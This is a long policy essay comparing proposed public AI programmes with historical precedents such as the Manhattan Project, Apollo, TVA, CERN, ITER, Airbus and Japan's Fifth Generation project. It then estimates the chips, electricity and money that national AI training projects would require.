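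Building a data centre does not produce a model, and companies are already building data centres themselves. They may need faster permits and more electricity from the government rather than a public competitor. Chips are harder to supply, because the most advanced ones are made in Taiwan, where even an official with General Groves's powers would have no authority. Wartime construction was fast partly because the Army could override other interests. It gave residents near Hanford little time to leave, and the government is still cleaning up the radioactive waste there. Congress could grant similar powers again, but it would have to decide whether the speed was worth the harm to people nearby.

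### Apollo as an alternative to the Manhattan Project

Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, accept the case for a huge national programme but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. They object that it was secret, led by the military and aimed at a single use. They think secret AI development would concentrate power and make the public suspicious. They blame the association with nuclear weapons for much of the public's distrust of nuclear power, which they say has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years.

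They prefer Apollo because civilians ran it in public and it produced technology with many uses. Their version for AI would fund education, personalised teaching, health care, cyber defence, safety research, shared data and new energy supplies. It would also support approaches that companies neglect and help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices taught farmers new methods. They would combine the programme with diplomacy with China to reduce the danger of a military race.

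Most of these projects may be worthwhile, but together they lack the single goal that made Apollo manageable. NASA could reject work that did not help land astronauts on the Moon. Officials running a programme for schools, hospitals, small businesses and power stations would have no such test, and could easily end up with conflicting goals, as the energy programmes did. Apollo was also less popular than its reputation suggests. Wellerstein notes in his Federation of American Scientists essay that many Americans saw it as extravagant Cold War propaganda at a time of social unrest.

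### What nuclear analogies miss

The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and his department now runs the Genesis Mission. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons misdirect policy. She examines who makes the dangerous decisions and how well anyone can control the technology.

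An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might help someone cause mass harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company executives answer mainly to investors. Gibbons concludes that the government should impose rules on every developer instead of relying on corporate goodwill.

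This is a good argument for outside control, but not necessarily for a government laboratory. Many Americans are uncomfortable with leaving nuclear launches to one person, and members of Congress have proposed limits on that power. A laboratory under the president could create the same problem unless Congress gave someone else a say over what the laboratory released.

Nuclear-armed states also work hard to keep control of their weapons and prevent accidental use, which the Pentagon calls "surety". But AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. Gibbons cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that controlling advanced AI is harder than guarding warheads. She wants stronger test environments now, and thinks public safety may also require delaying the most capable models and strictly limiting AI that improves itself.

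The nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many use the analogy as a source of concepts, as a warning about policies that would not work, or as a reminder that governments have considered radical ideas before. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country that won a race to powerful AI and then offered to share control might meet the same suspicion.

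### Secrecy, momentum and democratic control

The Manhattan Project could move quickly partly because Congress did not know what it was paying for. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Early money came from the president's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding in February 1944, while knowing almost nothing about the work.

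The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not stop Soviet spies. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety research. He therefore rejects postponing that research until just before powerful AI arrives.

Secrecy also made it hard to question the project's purpose. American scientists had feared a German bomb, but Germany never committed the resources needed to make one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argued that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the American project, and that without the project the Soviets could not have stolen the secrets they used to build their own bomb so quickly.

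By late 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the work continued. Officials had a reason to go on, because they hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, but this was a different purpose from deterring Germany. Wellerstein writes in a Federation of American Scientists essay that fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy on the bomb, and most of them assumed the United States would use it once it was ready. Scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion, but nobody in power took their proposals seriously.

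Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, sees similar reasoning among AI developers who continue building systems they consider dangerous. These developers also face financial pressures that the bomb's makers did not. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, points out that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas the AI boom depends on huge private investments and debt. A publicly funded laboratory could therefore be easier to stop, provided legislators knew what it was doing.

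Apollo shows that legislators can stop a programme they know about. Congress reduced NASA's budget after the mid-1960s, and NASA cancelled three planned Moon landings in 1970. A laboratory developing dangerous AI could not publish as much as NASA did, but it could tell Congress its cost, its purpose and any change in the threat that had justified it.

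## Lessons from public infrastructure and shared laboratories

Unlike a crash programme, which can wind down once it reaches its goal, a public computing service or joint laboratory has to keep working through changes of government and technology. Advocates of public AI therefore also look to slower ventures: an American power agency, a European physics laboratory, an international fusion reactor and an aircraft maker. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project is a less encouraging precedent, but a closer one, because it was a state AI programme.

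### The Tennessee Valley Authority

During the First World War, the US government began building a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power factories that would make nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for more than a decade about what to do with the site. President Hoover vetoed a plan for public operation in 1931 because he thought the government should regulate power companies instead of competing with them. Two years later, under Franklin Roosevelt, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to control floods, improve navigation and sell the electricity from its dams.

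Roosevelt also wanted public power to serve as a "yardstick" for private prices, as Welton, Phillips and Luke explain in *Not Just Another Utility* (2025). If a public agency could supply electricity for much less than a private company, customers would have reason to think the company was overcharging them. Private companies near the TVA cut their prices by an average of 30 per cent, according to *Financial History* (2022), and still made respectable profits because people used more electricity.

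It is harder to say how much of this TVA caused. Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared more than 15,000 markets and found that the gap between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. They think private companies kept prices down partly because dissatisfied towns could take over the supply. Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, found that Roosevelt's use of competition worked better than traditional regulation. Both findings suggest that a credible threat of public entry can lower prices, even if few customers switch.

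To provide a fair yardstick for electricity prices, TVA had to know what its own electricity cost, but its dams also served shipping and flood control. TVA's first chairman, Arthur Morgan, accused his fellow director David Lilienthal of wanting to charge most of the expense to those other purposes. According to Time's *Yardstick Explained*, Morgan said this would reduce the yardstick to "subterfuge". Roosevelt dismissed Morgan in 1938. A year later, Time reported that a congressional committee's majority, five Democrats and one Republican, had found his charges of mismanagement baseless.

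TVA eventually settled on a formula for dividing the shared costs among its three purposes. For each purpose, it estimated the cost of a separate system for that purpose alone, then subtracted what it had spent on that purpose directly. Each purpose's share of the shared costs was proportional to its remainder. In 1945 the remainder for electricity was $374.9 million − $128.6 million = $246.3 million, which was 40 per cent of the total for all three purposes. TVA therefore charged electricity with 40 per cent of the $346 million in shared costs, bringing the whole investment in power to $439 million.

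Charging half the shared costs to electricity would have raised that figure by only 8 per cent, while charging all of them would have raised it by 47 per cent. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects*, a 1943 engineering paper, had similarly argued in TVA's defence that even large disagreements about shared costs had a much smaller effect on the totals. But the separate systems were hypothetical, so TVA's engineers had to estimate their cost.

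Critics also objected to the interest and taxes that TVA did not have to pay. FEE, a free-market foundation, noted that including them raised some estimates of TVA's total cost from $884 million to as much as $1.2 billion. Federal power agencies can still borrow cheaply because investors expect the government to stand behind them, as Schmalensee (2016) explains in *Socialism for Red States in the Electric Utility Industry*. Official estimates put the total subsidy to these agencies at between $119 million and $668 million in 2010.

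The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) began as a competitor to private utilities and became a monopoly in its territory. After years of lawsuits, TVA and local public distributors bought out the Tennessee Electric Power Company in 1939 for $78.4 million. In 1959 Congress allowed TVA to finance itself by selling bonds but barred it from expanding beyond its existing territory, which protected private utilities elsewhere from its competition. TVA's own customers had little chance of leaving. When Bristol, Virginia, switched to a private supplier in the 1990s to save about $70 million over seven years, TVA threatened legal action and tried to take the town's industrial customers. Bristol returned in 2008, after wholesale prices had risen.

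Welton and colleagues argue that financial independence also weakened democratic control. TVA planned 20 nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, then cancelled several as costs rose and demand fell short of expectations. By the late 1990s it owed about $26 billion. Even so, Welton and colleagues find that its prices and carbon emissions are now below those of private utilities in the region. TVA's effect on prosperity is less certain. Income per person rose from 44 to 61 per cent of the national average in its first twenty years, but Kitchens (2014) compared counties in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development* and found that TVA had little impact on growth.

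In 2025 President Trump dismissed three board members of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), leaving the board unable to act for months. Grist's *The Nation's Largest Public Utility Is Going Back to Coal* reported that the board, with four new Trump appointees, voted in February 2026 to keep open two coal plants that TVA's planners wanted to close. A public AI agency that set a standard for private companies would need accounts that outsiders could check and a board that a president could not easily replace.

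### CERN

Twelve European states founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954. Members contribute a total of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, cost more than any member was willing to spend alone. The council approved it in 1994 with a construction budget of 2.6 billion francs. A 2001 review found the accelerator about 480 million francs over budget, so CERN borrowed money and postponed the opening. The United States, which is not a member, contributed $531 million to the collider and its detectors. In 2012 physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964.

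The United States had tried to build a larger collider by itself. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, because the estimated cost had grown from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. Both projects went over budget, but Congress had to approve the American project's funding every year, while CERN could spread its overrun across many years of fairly predictable contributions. Stable funding like CERN's would suit long-term AI safety research, whose results the members could publish. It would be less help to a laboratory with commercial rivals, because a delay of several years, which did not stop CERN from finding the Higgs boson, might lose an AI laboratory its customers.

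### ITER

ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Europe pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. A council of the members governs the project.

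Most contributions to ITER are components instead of cash. Each member gives the work to its own companies, which gain experience with the technology, and receives a fixed credit for each part regardless of its cost. This arrangement makes the project easier to defend in national parliaments, but nobody has a complete record of what it costs. Parts made in different countries also have to fit together. Europe and South Korea, for example, split the production of the nine sections of the reactor's steel chamber. In 2022 ITER announced that some sections needed repairs, partly because their edges did not match closely enough for welding.

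In 2006 ITER's partners expected to start the reactor in 2016 at a cost of about €5 billion. In 2024 ITER proposed starting research in 2034, and common estimates of the cost now exceed €20 billion. Some of the delay and extra cost came from building the first machine of its kind and from the pandemic, which slowed suppliers. Dividing the work also contributed, because the project's managers had little power over the national agencies that placed the contracts. An outside review in 2013 called for stronger central leadership. For a joint AI laboratory, contributions in cash would be simpler than contributions of equipment, since a large training run needs thousands of closely matched chips. If countries do contribute equipment, the laboratory's director should be able to reject parts that do not fit and buy replacements.

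### Airbus

Airbus also divided its work between countries, but it had to satisfy airlines. France and West Germany launched its first aircraft, the A300, in 1969 because no European manufacturer could match the American ones on its own. British engineers designed the wings, German factories made much of the fuselage, and French workers assembled the aircraft in Toulouse. For its first three decades, Airbus was a consortium of national companies that owned it and divided the work among themselves.

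Governments paid much of the cost of developing Airbus aircraft through loans that the company repaid from sales. If an aircraft sold badly, taxpayers lost money. In 2011 the World Trade Organization ruled that some of this support broke trade rules, and in 2012 it ruled similarly on American support for Boeing.

In the mid-1970s Airbus had trouble selling the A300, and unsold aircraft stood in Toulouse. It lent four to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines for six months, and in 1978 Eastern ordered 23. Subsidies kept Airbus in business until it found customers, but it still had to build aircraft that airlines wanted. In 2003, 34 years after the A300's launch, it delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time. Airlines gained a second large supplier to bargain with, which mattered more after Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

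Dividing the work continued to cause problems even after the partners merged into one company. German and French engineers on the A380 used different versions of the same design software, and in 2006 Airbus discovered that some of the wiring did not fit. The aircraft arrived about two years late. The "Airbus for AI" proposal tries to avoid permanent national quotas. Airbus had time to recover from its mistakes because an airliner stays competitive for many years, but the proposal's planners cannot count on having decades to catch up.

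### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. It spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, and set up a central institute in Tokyo under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. Companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent researchers to the institute and helped build its machines.

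The researchers committed to logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. From "Every bird has feathers" and "A robin is a bird", it can work out that a robin has feathers. The project designed special computers to draw many such conclusions at once, and its later machines linked hundreds of processors. The machines worked, but they were expensive and few people outside the project wanted them.

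Meanwhile, ordinary computers improved quickly because manufacturers could spread the cost of research over a huge market. If a special machine starts out ten times faster than ordinary ones, and their speed doubles every 18 months, its advantage lasts about five years, and building it can take most of that time. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered its software free to anyone, and a follow-up effort adapted it to run on ordinary computers.

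Specialised hardware can sometimes be a sound choice. GPUs are specialised too, but they had a large market in computer games before AI researchers adopted them. The Fifth Generation project trained researchers and published its work, but it made the costly mistake of tying a ten-year programme to one theory of AI and to hardware that suited little else. A government can reduce the risk of repeating that mistake by buying widely used equipment and reviewing its technical approach every year or two.

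### Dams, accelerators and chips

The Fifth Generation machines lost their advantage within a few years. Dams, accelerators and aircraft designs can stay useful for decades.

| Asset | Finished or entered service | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson Dam at Muscle Shoals | 1924 | More than a century, with repairs |
| CERN's Proton Synchrotron | 1959 | Still supplies protons to newer machines |
| Large Hadron Collider | 2008 | Until about 2041, with upgrades |
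| Airbus A320 | 1988 | Still in production, with newer engines |
| AI chip | A new generation about every two years | Five or six years in many companies' accounts |

Long-lived assets need continued funding. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Hydro Life Extension* (2025) records that 53 of TVA's 109 conventional hydroelectric units had low health scores in 2021. By April 2025, TVA had refurbished seven units within budget and gained 29 megawatts of capacity. But it could not use the extra power because nobody had checked whether the transmission connections could carry it, and two departments disagreed about who should pay to upgrade them.

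A repaired dam produces electricity as useful as a new dam's. An old AI chip still does the same calculations as before, but a newer chip does many more for the same price. Leaving out interest and repairs, €1 billion spent on a dam that lasts 80 years costs €12.5 million a year. The same sum spent on chips that last five years costs €200 million a year, or 16 times as much.

This causes trouble for governments that fix their budgets years ahead, as the EU does every seven years. Suppose a government has €7 billion to spend on AI chips over seven years, and the computing power that a euro buys doubles every two years. Let one unit be the computing power that €1 billion buys in the first year. The table compares two ways the government could spend its money with a company's spending of €7 billion every year, assuming all the chips keep working.

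| Units of computing power | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spends everything in year 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Government spends €1 billion a year | 1 | 7.2 | 24.9 |
| Company spends €7 billion a year | 7 | 50.7 | 174.3 |

If the government spends everything at once, it matches the company's computing power in the first year but has only 4 per cent as much as the company by the seventh. If it spreads out the purchases, it ends up with more than three times as much as it would have by spending everything at once, but it has less for the first three years and never has more than a seventh of what the company has.

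Slow purchasing makes this worse. If a government signs a contract for a particular chip in the first year and receives it in the fourth at the original price, it gets only about 35 per cent of the computing power the same money would then buy. It would do better to specify the performance it needs and choose the chip shortly before delivery. The building and its power supply can last for several generations of chips, so they are easier to plan on a public timetable. Older chips remain useful for teaching and for research on smaller models.

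### What a "TVA for AI" could borrow

In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim, a business professor at Furman University, applies the history of Muscle Shoals to today's technology companies. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the government's factories there and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Kim concludes that technological progress does not require the public to surrender its interests to private companies. He reports that advocates want the government to do more to manage computing, electricity and data, as well as AI models for nuclear fusion, code-breaking and defence. He does not say who would own the machines or how an agency would set its prices.

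TVA is a good precedent for the electricity and a reasonable one for the computing. An hour on a particular type of GPU is a fairly standard product, so a public provider could publish its costs and let customers compare them with cloud companies' prices. As TVA did with its dams, it would have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost to charge to each service. It would also have to include the cost of capital. Prices for finished AI models are harder to compare, because one model's answer may be worth much more than another's.

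TVA's dealings with AI companies show how easily the yardstick can fail. In August 2026 its board approved a new rate that makes data centres pay about 10 per cent more for electricity. WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026) reported that TVA presented the change on a single slide, without showing how it would protect other customers from higher bills. People outside TVA need to know which costs a price covers before they can use it as a standard.

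A public computing agency could also begin by taking over facilities built for another purpose, much as TVA did at Muscle Shoals. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Project on Public Options and Governance* published a proposal in March 2026 to turn data centres left idle by an AI crash into a public cloud. The government might get them cheaply, but many of the chips would be out of date after a long bankruptcy, so the power connections would probably be better value.

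A public cloud might be hard to close once it had outlived its purpose. Schmalensee points out that the benefits of federal electricity go to a few regions while taxpayers everywhere share the cost, so those who benefit have more reason to defend it than others have to object. When President Obama raised the possibility of selling the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2013, Republican lawmakers opposed him, although their party usually favours smaller government.

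CERN and TVA are encouraging precedents for sharing expensive equipment, and CERN is also one for basic research. TVA and Airbus suggest that a public or subsidised competitor can restrain private prices. None of the five cases shows that a public body can keep up when the leading product changes every few months. Airbus did overtake its rival, but that took 34 years, and its product changed slowly.

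The government may avoid that race by building the specialised models on Kim's list, because its laboratories could use a fusion model without winning customers from OpenAI. It could still repeat the Fifth Generation project's mistake by paying for a specialised system it no longer needs if commercial models improve enough to do the same work. It can limit the loss by spending more on experimental data and tests, which would help whichever model turns out to be best.

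## Working out the computing, power and money required

The number of chips largely determines how much electricity and money a government's AI project will take, whether the goal is a specialised fusion model or a rival to OpenAI's models. Three short formulas give a rough estimate.

### The formulas

The arithmetic in a training run is

C = n × p × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each in operations per second, u the utilisation and t the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

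Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia GPU released in 2022. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and half as many on more precise 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 does about 6.8 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations in 100 days. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so about 3,100 H100s could do as much arithmetic in 100 days.

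The peak power of the site is

P = n × w × o,

where w is the power each chip needs, including its share of the other computing equipment, and o is the facility overhead for cooling and electrical losses. The rating of the chip alone is misleading. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, multiplies it by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment between servers and 1.4 for the building. The product is 2.44, so a planner who budgeted only for the chips would order less than half the electricity.

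The yearly cost is

Y = f × K + E + S + V,

where K is the capital cost, f the fraction of it charged to each year, E electricity, S staff and V the cost of serving users. In a model of a typical large American data centre, Epoch AI charges 24 per cent of the price of servers and networks each year and 13 per cent of the price of buildings. These rates cover both depreciation and the cost of the money, which would be somewhat lower for a government that borrows cheaply. Electricity is average power times 8,760 hours times the price. The model assumes that equipment draws 71 per cent of its capacity on average, that overhead averages 1.14, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents.

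### Three sizes of project

The two smaller examples come from European plans. According to interface, a think tank, an EU AI factory has up to 25,000 H100-equivalents and a gigafactory has at least 100,000. The third example uses the figures for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has 1.112 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. That is about 851 watts and $32,200 per H100-equivalent, and the smaller examples use the same ratios.

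| | National research cluster | Model near the frontier | Frontier-scale project |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 100,000 | 1.112 million |
| Operations in 100 days | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 8 | 33 | 360 |
| Peak power of the site | 30 MW | 119 MW | 1,320 MW |
| Capital cost | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Yearly charge for capital | $165 million | $660 million | $7.3 billion |
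| Yearly electricity | $13 million | $50 million | $560 million |
| Yearly staff | $20 million | $250 million | $1.5 billion |
| Yearly total before serving users | About $0.2 billion | About $1 billion | About $9.4 billion |

The largest project has 3,000 staff at about $500,000 each. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues made a similar assumption in *CERN for AI*, the first costed version of the European plan. The staff budgets for the smaller projects are guesses, based on 100 people at $200,000 each and 500 at $500,000 each. Electricity costs far less than the hardware in every case. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a much higher power bill for the next generation of Nvidia chips, $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt (GW), but still puts depreciation at six times that bill, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

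The middle column is near the 2025 frontier. It exceeds the 4 × 10²⁶ operations of xAI's Grok 3, the most compute-intensive model known when Berg and Ho (2025) wrote *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* for Epoch AI. In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre by power, with 44 times the capacity of the research cluster. By November Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data centre capacities are estimates, many of them based on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

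The table's figures are optimistic because they are based on using every chip for a single run for 100 days. Developers also need trial runs to find out whether a design will work at a larger scale. Berg and Ho think this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

Advertised speeds can also inflate the result. IT-Online reports that Blue Swan, a planned Bavarian research machine, will deliver up to 11 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for AI training from 1,000 GPUs. This is about twice the ordinary 8-bit speed of those chips, probably because it includes a speedup from skipping zeros, which few training runs can use.

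Serving users is the hardest cost to predict. Answering needs only the prediction step of training, about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose ten million people each use 10,000 tokens a day from a model with 100 billion weights. The chips reach only 10 per cent utilisation, because answering one request at a time leaves them idle while data loads from memory, and the operator buys twice the average capacity to cope with busy hours. The service would then need about 2,300 H100-equivalents and cost roughly $17 million a year. If the same people each use a million tokens a day by running AI agents, it would need 230,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $1.7 billion a year. That is more than everything else in the middle column combined, so a government that offers free access should set a limit first.

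### Epoch AI's national project

Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could manage a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, if the government merged private AI computing and spent as large a share of GDP as it had on its major crash programmes. They were not recommending or predicting such a project.

They reached that figure in two ways. The first starts from money. At Apollo's peak, NASA as a whole took about 0.8 per cent of GDP, twice the share of Apollo alone, and the same share today would be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assumed three years of this spending, with 80 per cent going on hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year:

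0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹.

Here 2.2 × 10¹⁰ is the number of 16-bit operations per second that a dollar bought in 2025, 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days, 0.4 is utilisation, and the final 2 accounts for the switch to 8-bit numbers. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's, 0.4 per cent of GDP, would halve the result to about 2,800 times GPT-4.

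The second method extrapolates the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes that one owner holds most of the American chips, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho say these could do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The formula above gives only 1.8 × 10²⁹ at 40 per cent utilisation, and reaching their figure requires about 65 per cent. Depending on the method, the project would use between 5,700 and 14,300 times as much computation as training GPT-4, so "10,000 times" is best read as an order of magnitude.

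The power estimate has a bigger problem. Berg and Ho put the demand of all 27 million at 7.4 GW, or 274 watts each, although an H100 in its server needs more than four times as much. Their notes explain the gap:

- An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip.
- A facility overhead of 1.1 raises this to about 1,400 watts.
- Multiplying by 40 per cent utilisation lowers it to 561 watts.
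- Hardware that becomes 40 per cent more efficient every year, averaged over the years in which the chips ship, roughly halves that to 274 watts.

The third step is hard to justify. A chip running at 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed still uses much more than 40 per cent of its peak power, because moving data and waiting for it also use electricity. The grid connection also has to cover peak power demand. Without the third step, the project needs 18.5 GW.

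Chips have not become as efficient as the fourth step requires, either. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips and still needs 851 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling. At that rate, with an overhead of 1.4, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 32 GW. Berg and Ho thought that 8.8 GW of new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply the whole project. If it needs 32 GW, those plants would supply little more than a quarter of its power, so power could limit the project as much as chips.

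Other assumptions have held up better:

| Assumption in July 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| $244 billion a year is available | Four companies alone plan about three times as much for 2026 |
| An H100-equivalent costs about $43,000 in 2026, buildings included | Colossus 2 cost about $32,200 per H100-equivalent |
| US chips will reach 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 | Plausible, since the world had about 15 million in late 2025 and spending has grown |
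| One owner controls most of them | No sign of a merger |
| One site can house and power the run | The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is due to reach 2.3 GW in 2028 |

Without a merger, training runs will be much smaller. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Over 100 days, that would provide about 800 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Putting the chips under one owner therefore contributes more to Berg and Ho's result than extra money does, and only a government could bring that about.

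### Europe's 200,000 superchips

The €30–35 billion price in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint comes from the earlier *CERN for AI* plan, in which Juijn and colleagues estimated that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to be competitive in infrastructure with the leading companies by 2026. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, shortened this to being "competitive with the leading private companies", which is a larger claim. The original plan advised against trying to beat American developers at their own methods, because those developers had years of unpublished experience.

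The number was a good hardware forecast. Each superchip contains two B200 GPUs and does about as much computing as five H100s, so 200,000 of them equal roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI put the largest single site at 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 and projected 1.1 million for July. If Europe had installed all its superchips at one site by that spring, it would have had the world's largest AI data centre.

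But the plan allowed up to five campuses. If the computing had been split equally among five, each would have had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, the size Colossus 1 reached in February 2025. Anthropic, a leading developer, also uses several sites. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures and projections, it had access to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at four sites, not counting its share of Colossus 2.

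Juijn and colleagues budgeted too little power. They allowed 470 MW for the computing equipment, or 1,175 watts for each of the 400,000 GPUs, but the GPU alone is rated at 1,200 watts. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers and networks, the total is about 840 MW. At the plan's price of €14 million per megawatt for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, the difference adds about €5 billion to the cost. The €1.5 billion the plan sets aside for energy, however, fits the higher power figure better than the lower one.

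Europe did not buy the chips, and the number is now out of date. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a project that is a year late will need about 3.3 times as many chips (2^(12/7)) to hold the same position relative to the record.

### Public budgets and private ones

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*). The plans rose to as much as $745 billion in July and narrowed to $720–740 billion in October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). A project that took the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project would cost about $100 billion a year by the usual rounded estimate, or about a seventh of the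 four companies' planned spending. Berg and Ho's more exact figure is $122 billion, or about a sixth.

Actual public budgets are far smaller. The four companies spent about $2.3 billion a day in the third quarter. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the EU's €20 billion gigafactory fund in about ten days, and of the $5 billion that federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission in a little over two.

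These ratios understate the strength of a crash programme. The companies' figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of their AI hardware runs models for customers, so a government interested only in training would not have to match all of that spending. At Colossus 2's price, $122 billion would pay for more than three such sites every year, enough to compete with any single developer's training cluster, while the gigafactory fund would not pay for one.

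Finding a willing seller may be harder. Google alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, covering technical infrastructure and other supplies. But private spending may not continue at this pace. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and that all of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. He still expects them to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, but a government that waited for a downturn might pay less.

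### Buying, siting and powering the machines

A government can build its own data centres or rent computing. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on data centres owned by other companies, such as Oracle and Amazon. Using the table's figures, owning an H100-equivalent costs about $7,100 a year before staff, or 81 cents an hour if it is never idle. If researchers use it only 40 per cent of the time, each useful hour costs about $2, and a government that can rent for less should do so. An owner can detect low use within months by checking how many hours go unbooked.

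Juijn and colleagues warn that renting from foreign cloud providers would leave Europe as dependent on other countries for computing as it already is for chips. Rented capacity can also arrive late. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were behind with capacity, and a public laboratory would have less influence over such suppliers than Microsoft does. The laboratory could ask for a small first batch well before it needs the rest, and treat a missed date as a warning that the rest may be late too.

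If spreading a training run over several countries cut utilisation from 40 to 25 per cent, a 100-day run would take 160 days. Engineers can measure this loss before construction starts by running the same short training job in one building and then across two existing centres. A single site avoids the loss but needs all its power in one place, and one local dispute or equipment failure can stop all the work.

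**Chips and export rules.** Almost every plan outside China assumes the use of Nvidia chips, whose export the US government can restrict. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a rough idea of the cost of doing without them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW and $6.4 billion. That is about 2,100 watts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent, both around two and a half times the figures for Colossus 2. Cheaper construction in China offsets only part of the difference. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that the building for a 400 MW centre costs $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States.

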